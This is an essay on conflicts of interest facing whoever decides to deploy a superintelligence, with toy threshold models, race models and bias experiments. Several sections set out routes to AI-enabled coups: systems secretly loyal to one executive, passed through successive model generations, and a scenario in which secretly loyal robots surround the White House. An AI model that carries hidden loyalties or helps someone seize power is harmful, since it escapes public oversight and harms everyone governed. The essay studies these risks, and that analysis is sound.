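# Conflicts of interest when deploying a superintelligence would give the decision-makers vast power

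## What is being decided, and why is this conflict of interest unusual?

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but OpenAI and several of its competitors are trying to. If one of them succeeds, some person, company or government will have to judge whether the system is ready for use, and may also gain control through it. Doctors, auditors and lawyers have long worked under rules for situations where they could profit from their own professional judgments. Those rules deal mostly with money, but the decision-maker here would stand to gain power, possibly over a whole country or more.

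Deployment means putting a system to work with real authority or access. This includes releasing it to the public, but a company that lets the system run its research, or a defence ministry that lets it plan operations, has also deployed it, even if it is never released. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. The decision to give a system real authority may therefore be made out of public view, well before any release.

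There may not be a single decision. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) allows that superintelligence may arrive through a series of gradual advances and deployments, but he models one launch to make the trade-offs easier to see. He divides the wait before launch into two periods. The first lasts until a system is technically deployable, and its length depends on how hard the problem is and how fiercely companies compete. The second is any pause after that, which company leaders or policymakers might choose. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest in the first weeks and months of this pause, when they have the real system to examine. Whoever sets the length of the pause makes the readiness judgement, deciding when the system is safe enough, and its goals right enough, to deploy.

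Public discussion of that judgement mostly concerns one of its two halves, whether the system is safe. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can't Slow the Race* reports OpenAI's stated position that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system unless they can align it (give it the goals its makers intend) and control it robustly. The field is some way from meeting that standard. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

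The other half is whom or what the system serves. A system could fully meet OpenAI's standard and still answer to one person. Forethought argues that if alignment works, a few people can align the system to themselves, and that if it fails without anyone noticing, they may seize power with the system's help and then lose that power to it. Better control therefore reduces the danger from the system itself but makes it more valuable to be the person in control.

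### A conflict of interest is a situation

The most careful definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* separates a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients, from secondary interests, such as money, promotion or favours to friends. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will weigh too heavily in a judgement about the primary one. Most secondary interests are respectable in themselves. *Conflict of Interest*, a short teaching text, gives the example of a boss who asks you to pick the three best applicants for a job when one of them is your sister. You have a conflict before you read any of the applications, however hard you try to be fair.

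In a decision about deploying a superintelligence, the primary interest is the safety and freedom of everyone the system could affect. The secondary interest is whatever the decision-maker personally gains or loses by deployment, including power, money and status.

A conflict of interest is different from the bad faith or bias that can follow from it. Suppose a chief executive approves a system and it fails. If she knew the tests were bad and hid them, she acted in bad faith. If the tests were ambiguous and she interpreted them favorably because she wanted to launch, probably without noticing, she engaged in motivated reasoning. If someone with the same tests and nothing to gain would also have approved the system, she made an honest error. She had a conflict of interest in all three cases, and would have had one even if the launch had gone well.

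The National Academies reject two replies that people often give when accused of a conflict of interest, that their motives are good and that critics should judge the decision rather than their interests. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and trying seriously would be intrusive and slow. Most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side, and the readiness judgement seems likely to be one of them. In one version of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety tests can identify a clearly terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a ten per cent risk of catastrophe from a twenty per cent risk. If real tests are no more precise than that, the evidence leaves a lot of room for the decision-maker's wishes to influence the judgement.

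Rules on conflicts of interest concentrate on money. According to the National Academies, this is because money is easier to count, compare and regulate than other interests, not because it is necessarily more corrupting. Nobody has a comparable way to measure a stake in power.

The difference between a conflict of interest and what the same text calls a conflict of obligation matters particularly for governments. A president who fears that a hostile state will deploy first has a conflict of obligation, because safety and national defence are both duties and neither plainly comes first. The president's wish to stay in office creates a conflict of interest. National defence and the wish to stay in office may both favour deploying soon, and then it is very hard for an observer, or for the president, to tell which is motivating the decision.

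### How deployment could become power

Rulers' power is limited today because they need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to turn up. The argument that AI could make someone a ruler is that it could remove this limit. On the podcast AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalls a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it governed. He argues that with good enough AI, such a regime could replace the people who refused to cooperate. Forethought describes three routes by which this could happen.

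The most visible route is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A president could order AI systems into the civil service with instructions to put presidential directives first. An army could buy robot soldiers that its suppliers had trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for what happens when the two conflict. Such loyalty is not the default, since there will probably be public scrutiny and pressure for systems that obey the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, so they can have a private stake in the decision without planning to seize power.

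A system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while secretly working for somebody else, most likely an executive at a leading AI company. The executive would first replace human researchers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until the armed forces were using a system that had it. In 2025 the authors thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system unnoticed, because the work needed many skilled people. They worry that it will become easier once AI does that work, especially if outside auditors have weaker tools than the company they audit.

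Exclusive access to capabilities, by contrast, does not depend on getting AI into government. A small group with sole access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, weapons design and political strategy has an advantage over anyone who might oppose it. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects, and automation to reduce the number of people within each project who need access. When a company withholds its most dangerous capabilities from the public, even for good safety reasons, fewer people have access to them, and its chief executive may be able to insist on using them unmonitored.

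These routes reinforce each other. In one invented scenario, the head of a government AI project comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. His AI adviser, which only he can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Later, when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head's robots surround the White House. He then declares himself head of state and promises a "more rational governance structure". Davidson told AXRP that secret control of perhaps a tenth of military systems could be enough for such a takeover if the rest did nothing in a crisis.

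All of this rests on argument and scenarios, since nobody has staged such a coup. The authors say that every route needs AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and they think countermeasures started early could make the risk very low. But even an unlikely coup creates a conflict of interest if the person judging readiness can see that declaring the system ready might bring this kind of power within reach.

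### What a drug maker and an auditor do not face

A drug maker that assesses its own drug gains sales if it finds the drug safe. An auditor earns fees by keeping a client, and the code of conduct for American accountants, as the National Academies describe it, treats certain financial interests as threats to independence. The conflict over a superintelligence has the same structure but differs in five ways, none of which I would call small.

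The obvious difference from other conflicts of interest is how much the decision-makers could gain. A successful drug makes a company rich, but Forethought argues that a coup in the country leading AI development could ultimately give the coup's leaders effective control of the rest of the world, and that they could use AI to keep it indefinitely.

The failure that Bostrom models would kill everyone alive, whereas a dangerous drug harms the people who take it and a false audit harms those who relied on the accounts. The decision-maker would die too, which gives him a real reason to be careful. But he would share that loss with eight billion others and the power with hardly anyone, which can lower the level of safety he would accept.

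A successful deployment can also remove whoever would have punished a bad decision. A drug maker knows that regulators and courts will still be there in ten years. A ruler with an automated army and civil service has much less to fear from a court, and Forethought expects strikes and civil disobedience to lose their force once AI can replace the strikers. If deployment fails catastrophically, there may be no courts left. So the threat of later punishment, which helps restrain people in ordinary conflicts of interest, is weak whether deployment succeeds or fails catastrophically.

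A decision to deploy a superintelligence may also be irreversible, whereas companies can withdraw drugs and restate accounts. *Superintelligence*, the Oxford Martin School's summary of Bostrom's book of that name, compares humans to gorillas, whose fate now depends on another species, except that humans get to make the first move. The essay *We're all in this together* concludes that humanity cannot entrust its future to any one part of itself and should avoid any single moment that fixes the future for good. Gradual deployment would make the decision easier to reverse by letting people correct early mistakes, but only while somebody outside the project still had the power to insist on a correction.

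Finally, nobody is wholly disinterested. A hospital can usually find a doctor with no shares in the company, but a superintelligence might cure ageing or kill everyone, so every living person has a stake in when it arrives. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor gain from an early launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while people who are comfortable and secure can more easily wait. He adds that some individuals have further reasons to hurry, such as glory, profit and influence. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity.

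Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, strongly opposes Bostrom's conclusions. He calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, although he is 58 and would like to reach 65. People's views do not simply follow their age, as Bostrom grants. Effort can also bias people, and Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, distrusts the judgement even of those who have worked long and hard to make a system safe.

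Who decides still matters, even though everyone has a stake in the outcome. A pensioner who hopes for a cure is not in the same position as an executive who might end up running the country. The lack of a perfectly neutral judge is a difficulty the law has met before, and it is a reason to look for decision-makers whose stakes are smaller and point in different directions. Uncertainty about who would come out on top also helps because, as Forethought remarks, it gives even the most powerful leaders good reason to support protections against AI-enabled coups. That reason weakens for anyone who pulls clearly ahead.

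### The bias can also favour delay

The temptation discussed so far is to deploy too early, but whether it runs in that direction depends on the kind of system. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, distinguishes a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, from a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives. The distinction is fine, and either could more or less imitate the other, but it matters a great deal to the person deciding whether to deploy. Whoever commands a genie holds the power, so each month of further testing is a month without that power, during which a rival may gain it first.

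A sovereign that serves everyone would not give its builders such power. The best-known proposal for one is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The system would work out what all living people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and understood themselves better, and it would act where those wishes agree. One purpose of the design is to avoid tempting the programmers to take over the world.

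But denying the builders special power also means taking influence away from people who are already powerful. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that giving every living person equal weight would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people whose consent such a project would need. They may find another reason to wait, or may propose that the system serve a narrower group.

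Both moves can look prudent, and sometimes they will be. In an Arbital thought experiment, the ancient Greeks build such a sovereign. If they inspect its plans first, they will be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and will be tempted to overrule it. If they refuse to look on principle, an undetected fault may turn their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to let a single person inspect the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing else. Another is to have the system work out what the project's contributors alone would want if they too knew more and thought for longer, and give that idealised judgement a yes-or-no vote, in case most of humanity turned out to want something monstrous. Either safeguard would catch some disasters, but it would also give a few people, or idealised versions of them, a veto that could block a future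 mainly because they would matter less in it.

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of sovereign is far too difficult for a first attempt. He would start with a more limited system that carries out particular tasks, which would be much closer to a genie. Under his plan, the same people could be tempted first to hurry, while the system would obey them, and later to find reasons to delay handing over to a system that would not obey them.

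## How much can a private stake move the decision to deploy?

A private stake can distort a judgement of readiness in two ways. The decision-maker may accept a lower chance of success than the public would, or may overestimate the chance. A small model helps to separate these effects and show how they interact, though it is only an illustration because nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Let p be the probability that deployment succeeds. Success gives the public a gain G, failure causes a loss L, and never deploying counts as zero. The expected value of deploying is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p > L/(G + L). That fraction is the deployment threshold, the lowest probability of success at which a decision-maker would deploy. If failure is nine times as bad as success is good, for example G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 0.90.

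Suppose the decision-maker also receives a private prize, B, if deployment succeeds. She still counts the public's gain and loss in full, but adds her own gain. The expected value becomes p(G + B) − (1 − p)L, and the threshold falls to L/(G + B + L). With B = 2, the threshold is 9/12, or 0.75, so she would accept a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, whereas the public would accept one in ten.

One person's prize could count for twice as much as the gain to everyone else because B measures how heavily the prize weighs in her decision. That depends on how much she cares about other people as well as on how much power she would get. If she gave the public's interests only a thousandth of their proper weight, the same prize would count for a thousand times as much by comparison. A fairly decent person offered enormous power and a callous person offered much less could therefore have the same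 B.

A private stake can also bias her beliefs. Suppose that the evidence, read fairly, supports a success probability of 0.70, or odds of about 2.33 to 1. If motivated reasoning doubles those odds to 4.67 to 1, she believes the probability is about 0.82. She requires only 0.75, so she deploys, even though the expected result for the public is 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 9 = −2. The doubling is just an assumption, since how far interests distort sincere belief has to be measured in experiments.

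Neither effect alone would have led her to deploy. Without the bias, she would have seen that 0.70 was below her threshold of 0.75, and without the prize, her inflated estimate of 0.82 would still have been below 0.90. The two effects multiply when probabilities are expressed as odds. The public's threshold requires odds of 9 to 1. The prize reduces the odds she requires to 3 to 1, and the bias makes odds of 1.5 to 1 look like 3 to 1. So she will deploy once the evidence supports a probability of only 0.60.

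These two problems need different remedies. Independent testers might correct her estimate, but if the decision remains hers, she will still deploy at 0.75, knowing the risk. A rule requiring 0.90 would deal with her threshold, but if she also estimates the probability, a stronger bias could raise her estimate enough to satisfy the rule. A bias that quadrupled the odds would turn 0.70 into just over 0.90. Reducing B would raise her threshold and probably weaken her motive for wishful thinking, but it would do little about a bias that came from pride in the system or years of work on it.

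### When a rival might deploy first

So far the alternative to deploying has been never to deploy. A company or government with a nearly finished system is more likely to be choosing between deploying now and deploying later. Suppose that a delay for further testing would raise the probability of success from 0.70 to 0.95, but that a rival might deploy during the delay, with a success probability of 0.70. If the rival goes first, our decision-maker gets no prize. Her three possible payoffs are:

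- Deploy now: 0.70(1 + B) − 0.30 × 9 = 0.70B − 2.
- Wait, and the rival deploys first: 0.70 − 2.70 = −2.
- Wait, and the rival does not: 0.95(1 + B) − 0.05 × 9 = 0.95B + 0.5.

If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of going first, waiting is worth 0.30 × (−2) + 0.70 × (0.95B + 0.5), which comes to 0.665B − 0.25. Deploying now is better when 0.70B − 2 exceeds this, which means 0.035B > 1.75, or B > 50. If the rival's chance is 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.38B − 1. Deploying now is then better when 0.32B > 1, or when B is more than about 3.1.

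The difference is so large because hurrying raises her chance of winning the prize only from 66.5 to 70 per cent in the first case, but from 38 to 70 per cent in the second. If the rival's chance is below about 26 per cent, no prize could make her hurry, because waiting gives her both a safer system and a better chance of winning. If the rival's chance is 90 per cent, a B of about 0.4 is enough to make her hurry.

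With B = 0, waiting is better whenever the rival's chance is below 1, so in this model competition gives a disinterested person no reason to hurry. This result is relevant when a decision-maker says that the race leaves no choice, but it assumes that delay has no other downside and that the rival is equally careful. Both assumptions could easily be false.

Delay could be harmful if other dangers are serious. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that waiting gives researchers more time to work on alignment but leaves humanity exposed for longer to threats that a superintelligence might reduce, such as engineered pathogens. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the others. In the example with a 60 per cent rival, a disinterested decision-maker would no longer prefer to wait if the chance of an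 equally bad disaster before anyone deployed were more than one in eight.

A careless rival can also make deploying now the better choice. If the rival's probability of success were 0.50 instead of 0.70, its deployment would be worth −4 to the public. Waiting would then be worth 0.60 × (−4) + 0.40 × 0.5 = −2.2, slightly worse than the −2 from deploying now. So a person with no private stake could be right to deploy a system with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. But she would need a good estimate of the rival's timing and competence, which are hard to observe from outside.

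People can get the decision to deploy wrong without wanting power. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he concluded that the Germans would probably pursue a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Someone who would gain power by going first has an additional reason to overestimate a rival's threat, and less reason to notice the mistake.

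### What the published race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

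They then look for an equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that fraction is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, while five choose 0.2 and so face an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving e, the enmity, would lead two teams to choose full safety, but five would still run a 60 per cent risk.

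Information can also make the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A team has more reason to take risks with safety if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and can see a close competitor.

The private stake enters this model through e, the enmity between teams. If the teams did not care who won, they would all take full precautions, just as the decision-maker with B = 0 preferred to wait. But enmity can also include a sincere belief that the rival would govern badly. For a given e, the danger is the same whether a team fears its rival's rule or wants power for itself. The difference matters for remedies, because removing the private benefit of winning will not reassure a team that sincerely fears its rival.

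Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. He assumes two identical players, a winner who takes everything, and a catastrophe that harms both players equally, by an amount D. Let p be the probability that the system works, V its value to the winner if it does, and I the cost of deploying it. The player who deploys expects pV − (1 − p)D − I. The player who lets the rival deploy wins nothing but still faces the catastrophe, and so expects −(1 − p)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both cases, so deploying first is better whenever V > I/p, however large D is.

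For example, with p = 0.70, D = 9 and I = 1, a player wants to deploy first once V exceeds 1.4. But deploying has a positive expected value for that player only when V exceeds 5.3, and for a planner who counts both players' losses only when V exceeds 9.1. Tan calls the range between 1.4 and 5.3 the "suicide region", where each player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. If the catastrophe becomes twice as bad, the lower end of this region stays at 1.4 but the upper end rises to 9.1. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because a state that holds its fire can expect to survive.

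Tan also adds a "saviour premium", an extra incentive to go first for a player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The premium equals D times the difference between the two success probabilities, so with D = 9 and a ten-point difference it is 0.9. The players who most fear a catastrophe may therefore be in the greatest hurry, provided they also trust their own safety work more than their rivals'. Tan finds versions of this reasoning in public statements by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run competing AI companies.

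I/p contains no D because Tan assumes someone is about to deploy and compares leading with following at that moment. In the waiting model, this is the case where the rival is certain to go first, and deploying now is better for any B above zero, whatever the value of L. But if the rival might hold back, the size of the catastrophe matters again. When the rival is 60 per cent likely to go first, doubling L from 9 to 18 raises the B needed to make deploying now the better choice from about 3.1 to about 5.9. So Tan's result seems right for the end of a race in which neither side expects restraint, but too pessimistic for earlier stages. He acknowledges something close to this when he discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving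 first.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to states. It grants two assumptions that advocates of an American race usually make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed actors who put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival facing permanent inferiority might attack before the system was finished, a system able to defeat every army would be disastrous if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race.

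They call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a trust dilemma a state prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. Verification could therefore prevent a race by giving each side confidence that the other is holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a more formal model to explore how self-interest might also lead two countries to a moratorium. In that model, losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so when W is small the loser does nearly as well as the winner.

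Individual leaders make a state's decisions, and their interests can differ from the state's. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power inside the winning country as one of the harms of racing. It does harm the country, but it might be the main attraction for a president who expects to hold that power. If his private gain is large enough, he may prefer to race even when he is sure that the other side will hold back, which turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Verifying that the rival had stopped might then only confirm to him that he could win.

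### The most optimistic actor decides

A race can also begin among people who have no private stake and no hostility towards each other. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine several agents who want only the common good and could each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with an independent error, as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if even one agent overestimates its value enough. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

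If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent. Well-informed agents can compensate by going ahead only when their estimate exceeds a cut-off above zero. If they also know that actions of this kind are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

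A private stake makes the curse worse. If each of the four agents also expects a private gain of 0.5, half the size of a typical error, the chance that someone acts rises from about 50 to 77 per cent. Whoever acts will tend to have the most optimistic estimate, the largest stake, or both. So if several leaders of AI projects can deploy independently, it is little comfort that most of them are careful.

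Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should share their evidence, defer to an existing institution or hold a majority vote. A vote works well when errors are independent, because an outlier no longer decides the outcome. It works much worse if everyone voting would gain from deployment, since the typical voter is then biased too. They also note that a vote restricted to those able to act leaves out anyone who judged the project harmful and so never developed the ability. For superintelligence, this would exclude many of the most worried people.

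The case against acting alone can be overstated. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on the original paper's concession that history does not clearly show conformity to be better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset excessive deference to authority. I don't think the historical record settles much either way about deploying a superintelligence, because humanity survived all the earlier mistakes and could learn from them.

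### Leaders would die in a catastrophe too

A catastrophe would kill the decision-makers along with everyone else, so one might conclude that their interests already match the public's and that the power they stand to gain is no cause for concern.

The threshold model already includes this shared loss. The decision-maker who deploys at 0.75 counts failure as a loss of 9, just as the public does. Her threshold is lower because she values success at 3, while the public values it at 1. An entirely selfish person who values her own life at 9 and an ordinary citizen's share of the benefits at 1 will require 0.90, as the public does. Adding a private prize of 2 lowers her threshold to 0.75. Her interests match the public's only if her ratio of potential gain to potential loss is the same as the public's.

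A shared loss rules out the most extreme gambles, at least when there is no rival. The selfish leader would need a prize of 8 to accept even odds of catastrophe, so she would have to value power almost as much as her life. The shared loss also gives every leader a reason to support safety work that doesn't slow her own project, and to welcome an agreement she believes others will keep.

But how much the fear of death restrains her depends on her estimate of the danger. If wishful thinking has persuaded her that the chance of failure is 18 per cent when it is really 30, she will fear it too little. Competition weakens this protection further, since she may die in the rival's catastrophe even if she waits. In Tan's extreme case, the shared loss has no effect on who deploys first.

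Katzke and Futerman show how a state could decide to risk human extinction. The political scientist Nathan Sears claims that a threat to humankind is necessarily a threat to every nation's survival. Katzke and Futerman accept this but deny that a state must therefore put the threat to humankind first. In their example, the United States believes it would have a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence it built and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If the United States considers these two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk.

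The public might reasonably disagree. If China also had a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, holding back would carry only a 2 per cent risk of a catastrophe for humanity, compared with 10 per cent for going ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton took the same side when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humankind. A leader whose own power is at stake is tempted to treat defeat and extinction as equally bad.

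The public could also suffer a loss that the leader would not share, if the leader used a working system to rule. The model leaves this out because it counts any working system as a gain for the public. Suppose the leader's rule were bad enough to cancel that gain, so that G = 0. The public should then accept no risk of catastrophe to deploy the system, but a leader with a private prize of 3 would still accept a risk of 0.75. The leader could rule this way without anyone dying, so the fear of dying cannot prevent it.

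### When success would cost the decision-maker power

An official who would lose influence to a sovereign that serves everyone has a private stake against deployment. If that loss reduces his gain from success by C, the chance of success he requires is L/(G − C + L). With C = 0.5, it rises from 0.90 to about 0.95, so he would block a system with a 93 per cent chance of success, which the public should want. At C = 1 he would require certainty, and if C is greater than 1, no evidence could persuade him to deploy.

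The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. When any one of several people can block a good action, the decision falls to whoever is most pessimistic or has the most to lose. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union often used its veto in the early years to keep out new members. If an action has a true value of +1 and the errors are the same as before, a group of four people who each hold a veto would wrongly block it about half the time. If each also expected a private loss of 0.5, that would rise to 77 per cent. Giving vetoes to more people with private stakes is therefore a poor way to correct for the first person's stake.

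With G = 1 and L = 9, wrongly blocking a deployment harms the public much less than wrongly allowing one. Tan argues on similar grounds for erring towards delay, since he regards postponed benefits as finite and recoverable, although people who die while waiting cannot recover them. Still, if failure would be nine times as bad as success would be good, an incumbent who is too cautious is less dangerous than someone who is too eager to deploy.

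But incumbents may not stay cautious once a rival is close to deploying. In the 60 per cent example, a leader might care little about the prize but fear losing the position he already holds. If he would lose 5 from a rival's success, and deploying first would protect him, rushing becomes attractive even with B = 0. Waiting exposes him to an expected private loss of 0.60 × 0.70 × 5 = 2.1, more than the 1 that the public gains from the delay. He might also try to stop the rival by force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up in such a race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

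## Do interests and power distort sincere judgement?

The example in the last section assumed that motivated reasoning doubled the odds a decision-maker gave to success. Nobody can test this on a chief executive with a finished superintelligence. But since the early 1990s, economists, psychologists and lawyers have studied a similar effect by measuring how far people's honest predictions move when an experimenter assigns them a side. These experiments give good reason to believe that an interest shifts sincere judgement, though the size of the shift varies a lot between them. The evidence that power does the same is weaker.

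### One case file, read from two sides

Several of these experiments use the same lawsuit, adapted from a real case in Texas. A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision that no witness saw. The driver had been drinking earlier in the day, the motorcyclist may have been careless, and the physical evidence is inconclusive. Participants all read the same 27 pages, take the role of one side, and guess what a judge who read the same file awarded. They earn a small bonus if their guess is close to the judge's actual award of $30,560, which gives them a reason to guess honestly. They then have half an hour to negotiate a settlement.

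*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that in the first version, run in 1993 with 160 students, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants'. The gap between the sides' views of a fair settlement was even larger, at $17,709. Each side remembered more of the arguments that favoured it. Pairs with a bigger gap took longer to settle and were more likely to fail to reach a settlement.

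This did not prove that taking a side caused the failures. Stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by changing only when participants learned their roles. The economist David Autor describes the design in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). One group learned their roles before reading the file. The other group read it, predicted the award and judged what was fair before learning their roles. Both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake.

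*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) later reported that people who learned their role only after reading the case showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. So the bias seems to arise while people are reading. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the experiment was that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it.

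*Creating Convergence* reports another experiment, with 98 business students in 49 pairs. Among the 26 pairs who negotiated as usual, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle, although every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. The other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between their predictions was $4,676, and 4 per cent failed to settle.

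### How large is the effect?

The original results probably overstate the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants again settled less often when they knew their role before reading the case, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how credible different hypotheses are given the data, assigned most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, and they report that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole link between knowing one's role and failing to settle. I find their verdict a little generous. We would expect a small effect in the same direction if the original finding was real but inflated, but chance could also produce one if there were no real effect.

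Stark and Milyavsky's own experiment also suggests a smaller effect, at least on predictions. They gave an updated version of the case, with an award of $45,840, to 468 students at twelve American law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side or the other. Half listed the weaknesses in their client's case before answering. The table compares the other half with the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Participants without the listing exercise | Gap in predicted award | Gap in "fair" settlement |
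|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 160 students | $14,527 (48% of the award) | $17,709 (58%) |
| Babcock and colleagues | 52 business students | $21,783 (71%) | not reported |
| Stark and Milyavsky | 232 law students | $8,172 (18%) | $16,351 (36%) |

The $8,172 gap in predictions fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the gap in fairness judgements clearly met it. Relative to the spread of answers, the fairness gap was about as large as in 1993. So people may be better at predicting a neutral judge's decision than at separating what is fair from what suits them.

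Law students showed a clearer bias when predicting the outcome of a different legal case. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students argue an insider-trading case in groups of three, with one acting for the government, one for the defendant and one as the judge. Afterwards each student anonymously predicted how the Supreme Court would rule. About 50 per cent of the students acting for the government predicted a government win, compared with 20 per cent of those acting for the defendant and 40 per cent of the judges. Most students had received their roles less than an hour before, but the bias was about the same in one class that had received them five days earlier.

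A rough calculation turns these results into the odds used in the last section. Students were on average about 71 or 72 per cent sure of the outcome they predicted. If both sides were equally sure, the government's lawyers gave the government about a 50 per cent chance and the defendant's lawyers gave it about 37 per cent. If both sides were also equally biased, each had multiplied the odds of its own success by about 1.3. This is well short of the doubling I assumed, but in that example it would still raise an estimate of 0.70 to just over 0.75, enough for the decision-maker with a private prize to deploy.

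Spamann's students also gained nothing by predicting a win for their side. He prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because earlier research found that the bias persists after people give up the role and any motive that came with it. A lawyer who has arranged the facts into a convincing story may keep believing it afterwards. Likewise, an executive who has spent a year making the case for her system might remain too confident in it even after losing her private stake.

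### Professional judgement and self-deception

Auditors are a closer comparison with whoever judges whether a superintelligence is ready to deploy, because the public relies on them to be impartial. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied their position in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Participants estimated the value of a company, and some did so on behalf of a buyer or a seller. To check whether participants were knowingly slanting their reports to please a client, the experimenters also asked for private valuations and paid for accuracy. The private valuations were skewed in the same direction as the public ones, which suggests that participants believed what they reported.

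Whether a distorted judgement is sincere matters for policy, because threats of punishment work best on people who know they are misreporting. An auditor who believes a slanted valuation does not know of any misreporting to confess, and neither would a safety team that had convinced itself of an optimistic reading of its tests.

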